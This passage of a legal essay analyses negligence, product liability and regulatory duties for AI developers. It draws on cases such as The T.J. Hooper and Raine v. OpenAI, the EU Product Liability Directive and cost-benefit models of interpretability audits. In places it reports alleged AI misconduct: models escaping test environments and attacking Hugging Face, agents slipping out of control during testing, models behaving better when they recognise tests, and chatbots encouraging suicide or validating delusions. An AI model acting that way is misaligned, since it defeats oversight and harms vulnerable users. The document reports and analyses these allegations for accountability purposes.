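States apply section 14's rule differently. In California, breaking a statute or regulation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. New York courts treat the breach of a statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself, but they treat the breach of an agency's regulation as only some evidence of negligence. The difference could matter under the RAISE Act, because the Department of Financial Services may write many of the detailed rules.

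A developer that ran every test these laws require but did no interpretability work would not have broken any of them, so a claimant could not rely on section 14. Under section 16, the developer can show the jury that it complied, and the claimant can reply that a reasonable developer would also have examined the model's internals, which is a question the statutes don't settle.

How much weight compliance deserves depends on the rule. According to a comment in the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, a court might treat compliance as conclusive if the rule is recent, addresses the very issue in the case, and came from a thorough, expert process. SB 53 is recent, but it doesn't address whether a particular set of tests was adequate. The European Code comes much closer because it addresses how developers should test for particular risks. But it wouldn't bind an American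 court, and it covers systemic risks rather than individual injuries.

A claimant relying on a breach has similar problems. Someone hurt by a chatbot's advice on medication is probably not among the people SB 53 was designed to protect. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised. Even if that is correct, an injured person would also have to prove causation by showing that publishing the assessments would have prevented the injury.

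SB 53 also creates an awkward incentive for developers to promise less, because skipping an interpretability study breaks the law only if the developer promised the study in its framework.

### *The T.J. Hooper*

A developer might also argue that most of its competitors do no more than it did. The leading case on that argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand decided fifteen years before he set out his formula. In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. The only sets aboard were the captains' own, and they were out of order.

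The tugs' owner pointed out that the industry had no general practice of supplying receivers. Hand agreed that only one company supplied them, but held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts make the final decision. A suitable receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable. Causation was easy to establish because one captain testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast.

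The case means that a developer cannot defend itself just by showing that nobody else studies models' internals. But a claimant would have to show that interpretability, like the radio, is affordable and reliable. Cost would rarely be an obstacle when the developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but reliability would be, because internal tools gave mixed results in the auditing experiments. A claim that the developer did no interpretability is therefore too general to succeed on its own.

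A narrower complaint could succeed. Anthropic published its check of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. If a rival had reason to think its own model behaved better in tests, a claimant could ask why it did not run a similar check. The rival could not defend itself merely by saying that Anthropic was the only company doing so. In *The T.J. Hooper*, only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the court still held another tug owner liable for not having them.

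The Code of Practice may help form an industry custom. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations around the world. If so, a plaintiff could use competitors' compliance against an American developer that tests less than the Code requires, even though the Code has no legal force in the United States. A developer that meets the Code can cite it as custom, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could still require more.

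### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, a developer may also be liable in the EU without proof of carelessness. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after that date, and may cover an older model if the developer later modifies it substantially. A separate proposal would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

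A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes these easier to prove.

The first is disclosure. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as red-teaming results or incident records. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

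The second is a presumption for complex cases. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The Directive's introductory text gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. So a patient to whom a chatbot recommended a dangerously wrong dose would not have to trace the error through the model's weights.

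This presumption resembles the Bendectin rule that a claimant need not prove a mechanism, but it goes further because the developer must then disprove the presumed fact. The developer could try to do so with behavioural evidence, by rerunning the patient's conversation 10,000 times. If the model always gave the right dose, a court might doubt that it was at fault, but if the error reappeared in 200 of the runs, the results would strengthen the claim against the developer. A model would not be defective just because its developer could not explain it, but the developer would have fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

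A developer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when the developer released the product or while it still controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what a typical company knew. In a 1997 case about an earlier version of this defence, the EU's Court of Justice held that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. An interpretability method would therefore normally count if a rival had published it, but not if the rival had kept it secret. Member states can choose to exclude the defence.

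The defence would seldom cover ordinary chatbot failures, because someone could have found them by asking the right questions. It is much better suited to a flaw that only a secret key can trigger. The harder cases lie between these, where only a study of the model's internals could have exposed the flaw. In negligence, a developer can argue that such a study was too new to rely on. Under the Directive, the developer must prove that the best accessible methods could not have discovered the defect, which will be difficult if it never tried them.

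Like the Restatement, the Directive treats breach and compliance unequally. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. Compliance is a defence only if the rules caused the defect. No court has yet decided whether Article 55 is such a safety requirement.

### Investigations under existing powers

Regulators have meanwhile begun to use their existing powers. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each request ran to more than 50 pages, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs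 testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh the injury. That comparison resembles Learned Hand's formula. A practice can be deceptive if a company makes a factual claim without a reasonable basis, so a developer that advertises a model as safe needs evidence that it is. Good behavioural tests could be enough, but only if they test what the company told the public.

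California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and broke its own policies. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

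The complaint argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". It does not blame OpenAI for failing to understand them. By its reasoning, a developer that cannot explain its model should take more care over containment and monitoring, and cannot use its lack of understanding as an excuse.

The European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring. Formal investigations could open in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson said officials were still assessing the companies' replies, according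 to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies, because the incidents happened during tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition does not fit an agent that escapes onto the internet by accident very well.

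The exclusion would be harder to rely on for a model that was already on sale. If it applies, the Act would require companies to attack their own models but would not cover some of the harm those attacks cause. The exclusion would not protect companies from a negligence claim, because the general duty of care has no exception for research.

### The argument over a safe harbour

Some developers would like compliance to count for more than section 16 allows. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, and earlier drafts would have given certified developers legal protection in injury suits. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

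Supporters of a safe harbour argue that a developer must choose among thousands of possible tests before release, while the one that would have revealed a flaw is easy to identify after an injury. With clear rules, the developer would know in advance how much testing is enough. Specialists would write those rules, whereas jurors must learn the subject from opposing experts during a trial. Protection would also encourage companies to accept voluntary audits, which currently offer them little certainty and produce documents that a claimant could use against them.

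But a safe harbour would remove much of the reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose that after all the required tests there is a 2% chance that a model still has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm, and that a further study would catch a quarter of such flaws. On average, the study would prevent about $500,000 of harm. If it costs $100,000, a careful developer should pay for it, but a developer with full legal protection would save the money and leave the people it injured to bear the loss. The same problem would arise whether the study used interpretability or better behavioural tests.

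The rules may also go out of date quickly. Neither Anthropic nor the British institute had expected the conduct they discovered in July 2026, and a list of required tests written in June would probably have left it out. Under section 16, a court can consider what developers have learned since the legislators wrote the rule. A fixed safe harbour would prevent the court from doing so until somebody amended it.

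The case against treating compliance as a defence is strongest for SB 53, because the developer chooses the tests and judges the results. Moses points out that California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. Even the FDA's independent review does not completely protect drug companies, as Wyeth's loss to Diana Levine showed, so it would be odd to give an AI company more protection for following a plan it wrote itself.

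A limited presumption would be easier to defend. An independent body could set the tests for a particular risk, such as encouraging suicide, and check the results with access to the developer's records. A developer that passed would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but only for that risk. It would lose the presumption if it withheld evidence, changed the model without retesting it, or ignored reports of injuries. Auditors approved under SB 813 could do this work, but the criteria for approving them are not due until May 2027, and no developer has to use one.

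## Chatbot injury suits and how a failure to investigate would be proved

Families who sue over chatbots have to build their case largely from the developer's own records, because there is no safe harbour and no agreed set of tests. No court has yet decided whether a chatbot company tested its model carefully enough, so the claims about testing in these suits are still allegations.

### Three early suits

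Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to characters on its chatbot app and died by suicide. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, their former employer. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company, in a filing published with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Garcia alleged that the company gave children access to the app without adequate safeguards, and that Google had earlier refused, on safety grounds, to release a similar chatbot. If it did, the founders probably knew of the danger before they released anything, and releasing the app anyway would be a different failing from running too few tests.

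In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims, including negligence. A judge deciding whether to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about the company's testing. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of law, and that most states allow some product claims without proof of carelessness. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the company investigated the risks properly.

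*Raine v. OpenAI* has more to do with testing. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it and encouraged his suicide, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC. Ramakrishnan summarises their claims about the launch of GPT-4o, the model he was using. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google release by one day and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

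The parents also criticise the quality of the tests. They allege that GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it on single prompts. They say the score was 73.5% when OpenAI later tested the same model on multi-turn conversations. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but never stopped a conversation.

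OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including with "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. It also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

Both accounts of the testing could be largely true, because a company can run good tests in a week and a model can pass tests that don't resemble months of conversation with a teenager. The most useful evidence would be the original test plan, the tests that OpenAI dropped and, as *Vassallo* requires, some indication of what those tests would have found. None of these allegations depends on the model's internals, and if the 73.5% figure is right, a longer behavioural test might well have revealed the problem, although the later test may also have used harder questions.

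*First County Bank v. OpenAI* concerns a ChatGPT user, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The bank, as executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft that December. According to Edelson PC (2026), which also represents the estate, the bank alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions over months and validated his belief that his mother was a threat. The bank repeats the allegation about the single week of testing and adds that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a board it shared with OpenAI, "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". If that is correct, a business partner could be at fault for relying on an investigation that it knew was incomplete.

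The bank may find causation harder to prove than the Raines, because a man's violent crime came between the chatbot's answers and the death. OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that suit because the state case would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling did not address OpenAI's testing.

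In February 2026, a San Francisco judge joined *Raine*, *First County Bank* and ten other suits into one proceeding, although the claimants in those two cases had opposed this. The order paused all twelve suits until a new judge took over. By August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Other suits are still being filed, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private claimants.

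### Evidence from the developer's files

No single federal standard defines what a careful AI developer does. Och, in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts to assemble one from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert witnesses and later judgments about which precautions were possible. Internal policies could be especially damaging to a company, for example if its own plan called for two months of red-teaming and it allowed one week. Och advises companies to promise only what they actually do, rather than avoid writing policies.

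Developers can also lose cases through poor record-keeping. Because they update models often, a claimant may have trouble showing which version gave the harmful answers. A developer that keeps old versions and detailed logs can rerun the conversation and show how often the failure recurs, which may help either side.

Even with all the documents, a claimant needs an expert to explain them to a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that many experts outside the big AI companies used to work for them and may still hold shares in them. Independent testing groups depend on the same companies for access to their models. A claimant with good evidence may therefore find no qualified witness willing to explain it.

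### Inferring carelessness from what the model did

Ramakrishnan proposes using the model's behaviour itself as evidence of breach. The proposal draws on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that normally happens only when somebody has been careless. Product liability law has a similar rule for obvious malfunctions, which helped Ida St. John in her suit against Toyota.

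Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model behaved much as a human agent might, and whether the same behaviour by a person would have been a serious crime or intentional wrong. Or it could ask whether the model violated a clear safety expectation of users or other people. Urging a user to commit suicide would meet either definition, as would confirming a user's delusion that a relative is plotting murder. A reasonable but mistaken medical diagnosis should not count, because liability for every such error would discourage companies from offering a valuable service.

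Under the weaker version of the proposal, the jury may infer breach from a malfunction but does not have to. Under the stronger version, the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care.

| Rule | What the claimant needs on breach to reach a jury | Who loses on breach if the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Evidence that the developer failed to take some reasonable step | Claimant |
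| Permitted inference | Proof of the malfunction | Claimant |
| Shifted burden | Proof of the malfunction | Developer |

Under either version, a large test record would protect a developer less. Suppose a developer has run three million test conversations without a failure, and a claimant has one real conversation in which the model encouraged a suicide. If the claimant has no expert, the developer could ask for summary judgment under the ordinary rule, because nobody has identified anything it should have done differently. If the law permits an inference, the case goes to a jury, which may still find the test record more persuasive. If the burden shifts, the developer has to persuade the jury that its tests were a reasonable way to look for this kind of failure, which would be hard if each test was a single question and the real conversation lasted for months.

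The inference rests on the idea that a developer whose model fails so badly either neglected a precaution that would have detected a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This is less certain for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a careful company's model encourages suicide in one of every ten million conversations with distressed people, and a careless company's model does so in one of every 100,000. If each handles a billion such conversations, the careful company will have about 100 failures and the careless one about 10,000. Both will face claimants with shocking transcripts, and a jury cannot tell from one transcript whether the company was careful.

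The failure rate would be much better evidence, and usually only the developer can work it out. That is a good argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer. A company with a low rate could produce its records, while one that never measured the rate would have trouble explaining why.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers say they took reasonable precautions. A company that admitted releasing a dangerous model it could not control would also risk punitive damages. Choi doubts that a developer could avoid liability by treating the model as an independent actor that broke the chain of causation, since releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself a reason to hold the developer responsible.

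California has ruled out a version of that argument. A statute in force since 1 January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a developer can present clean test results as evidence that it had no reason to expect the failure. The deaths in *Raine* and *First County Bank* happened before the statute took effect, so the parties could argue over whether it applies to those cases.

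### The incentive not to look

A company that investigates thoroughly also produces documents that claimants can use. Suppose a test shows that a model encourages suicide in one of every 10,000 conversations with distressed users. The result helps a claimant prove that the model can cause this harm, and it shows that the company knew. A company that never ran the test would have no such result in its files. If the company that ran it then released the model unchanged, a jury might award punitive damages.

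Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability may discourage developers from looking for risks or following up the ones they find. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test their products and report the results. AI developers' statutory duties to evaluate models or publish safety plans only partly match those requirements.

How a developer releases a model can have a similar effect. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's own website to attack a company, the company may be able to prove it from the developer's logs. If the developer has published the weights, the company may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. The causation rule then favours the riskier kind of release. Strict liability would not solve this, because victims would still have to prove causation. It would also remove one reason for caution, the possibility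 that a jury would find the riskier release negligent.

Requiring the developer to prove that it had taken care would somewhat reduce the temptation to avoid creating evidence, since a developer with no records would struggle to do so. But a claimant would still have to prove causation, and the developer might still avoid creating evidence that could support punitive damages.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme would cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of that damage, while an advanced one would cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% chance.

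The advanced programme costs $40 million more than the basic one and prevents an average of $1 billion in harm, so it is clearly justified under Learned Hand's formula. But the company cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so the extra protection is worth only $25 million to it. A purely self-interested company would therefore choose the basic programme under strict liability. It has more reason to pay for the advanced programme under negligence, because a jury might then find that it had taken reasonable care and owed nothing.

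Legislatures could add penalties to counter these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that harms someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not employ competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could also be personally liable if their company had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was using. If one company routinely used a particular interpretability check, this rule could eventually make the directors of a comparable company that did not use it personally liable for a disaster the check might have prevented.

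Ramakrishnan nevertheless doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough, because the companies hold most of the expertise and information about their own models. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that the law should require developers to investigate, and should give officials or independent firms the power to check that they do so properly before anyone is hurt. In 2024, Ramakrishnan thought detailed regulation might be premature and favoured building on tort law, but has changed position now that dangerous capabilities have begun to appear. Gabriel Weil still wants to rely mainly on tort law.

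The argument for outside oversight seems persuasive on the narrow question of investigation. A lawsuit can punish a company for missing a risk, but it usually comes years later and only after an injury. An inspector with a right of access could ask for a missing test before release, and the company could not avoid the request by keeping no records.

### A professional standard of care

The reasonable-care standard assumes that a jury can work out what a sensible developer would have done. Choi thinks this is difficult in a field where experts disagree about good practice and methods change quickly. One alternative is the "customary care" standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, under which professionals are liable only if they depart from established practice. Following a recognised minority school of thought is enough to meet this standard.

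Under a customary standard, a developer would not be in breach merely because its model was opaque, since its competitors' models are opaque too. Similarly, a doctor would not be in breach merely for prescribing lithium without fully understanding how it works, since other doctors do the same. Developers who favour interpretability and those who favour black-box testing could also count as separate schools, each judged by its own methods. A customary standard would protect developers more than *The T.J. Hooper* does, since that decision lets a court find an entire industry's practice negligent.

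A customary standard would still have some force. If developers normally spent two months red-teaming a new model, a company that spent only a week would need to show that some respected part of the profession accepted this. Expert witnesses would have to describe the usual practice in court, which would make it more public. Choi adds that companies would remain liable for practices so bad that anyone could recognise them, and recommends compiling a list of these, as organisations have done in cybersecurity. Releasing a model after it failed an important safety test, without trying to find out why, would be an obvious candidate for this list.

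The main weakness of a customary standard is that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so if their common practice is poor, the standard would protect all of them. Choi, however, sees an advantage in such a small community, because its members may find it easier to agree on standards.

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma would go further and make AI engineering a profession, with a licence required to build commercial AI products. Engineers would write technical standards for each field and discipline colleagues who broke them. Sharma aims to improve engineers' decisions before a product exists and to give them some independence from employers who want to release it quickly. If the Raines' allegations are true, licensed staff at OpenAI might have been able to refuse to approve GPT-4o after a week of testing, and an executive would have found it harder to overrule them.

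A licensing body would have to decide what its members must understand before they approve a model. It could follow medicine and accept good test results for an ordinary chatbot, but require some study of the internals for a model that controls a power grid. Requiring a full explanation of every large model would stop its members from building them. Licensing works best when a profession agrees on what its members should know, and AI safety has few settled methods.

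### What an internal audit is worth

Learned Hand's formula is one way to judge whether a developer should have examined its model's internals. Suppose, for illustration, that auditing the internals costs $5 million and that a serious flaw would cause losses of $2 billion. The audit breaks even if it reduces the chance of that loss by 0.25 percentage points. If it reduces the chance by only 0.1 points, it saves an average of $2 million, and reasonable care does not require it. If it reduces the chance by 0.5 points, it saves an average of $10 million, and the developer should pay for it.

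The reduction has to be measured against the tests the developer already runs. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has the flaw. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of overlapping methods, that behavioural tests would find it 60% of the time and an internal audit, used alone, would find it 30% of the time. The tests leave a 0.8% chance of an undetected flaw. If the developer fixes whatever it finds at no further cost, the value of the audit depends on how often it would find the flaw when the tests miss it.

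| Flaws the audit finds | Reduction in the chance of loss | Average saving | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the tests also find | None | $0 | No |
| The same share of those the tests find and those they miss | 0.24 points | $4.8 million | Just short |
| Only those the tests miss | 0.6 points | $12 million | Yes |

The audit detects flaws at the same rate in all three rows, so a claimant cannot win just by proving that the rate is 30%. The claimant has to show that the audit would have found something the other tests missed. Results from auditing experiments are far too inconsistent to estimate that extra benefit to within a tenth of a percentage point.

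Poor behavioural tests make the audit more valuable. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the existing tests might find the flaw only 20% of the time. The chance of an undetected flaw is then 1.6%, and an audit that finds 30% of those flaws prevents an expected $9.6 million of harm. A developer that has reason to distrust its test results therefore has a weaker excuse for not looking inside the model. But if the flaw could cause only $100 million of harm, even an audit that removed the entire 2% risk would save an expected $2 million, less than its $5 million cost.

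A claimant may do better by pointing to a cheaper precaution. Suppose a month's delay would cost $4 million and let the developer test long conversations, which would reveal half of the flaws the original tests missed. The delay would cut the chance of loss by 0.4 percentage points and the expected loss by $8 million, so the developer should wait. An internal audit after the delay that found 30% of the remaining flaws would cut the expected loss by only another $2.4 million, which would give the developer a good reason to skip it.

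The downsides of delay include the benefits that users lose while they wait, which could be considerable for a model that gives good medical information. A jury is likely to be less sympathetic if the company hurried mainly to launch a day before a competitor.

A narrower release reduces the possible loss but not the chance that a flaw exists. If the developer offered the model to a tenth of its users for three months, the model might cause at most $200 million of harm in that period, rather than $2 billion. In the middle row of the table, the audit would then save about $480,000 for that period, far less than it costs. The developer would have to monitor conversations and respond to warnings. It could, for example, start with adults and keep the model away from teenagers until it had tested the kinds of conversation that the Raines describe. A developer that publishes its model's weights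 cannot limit access in this way.
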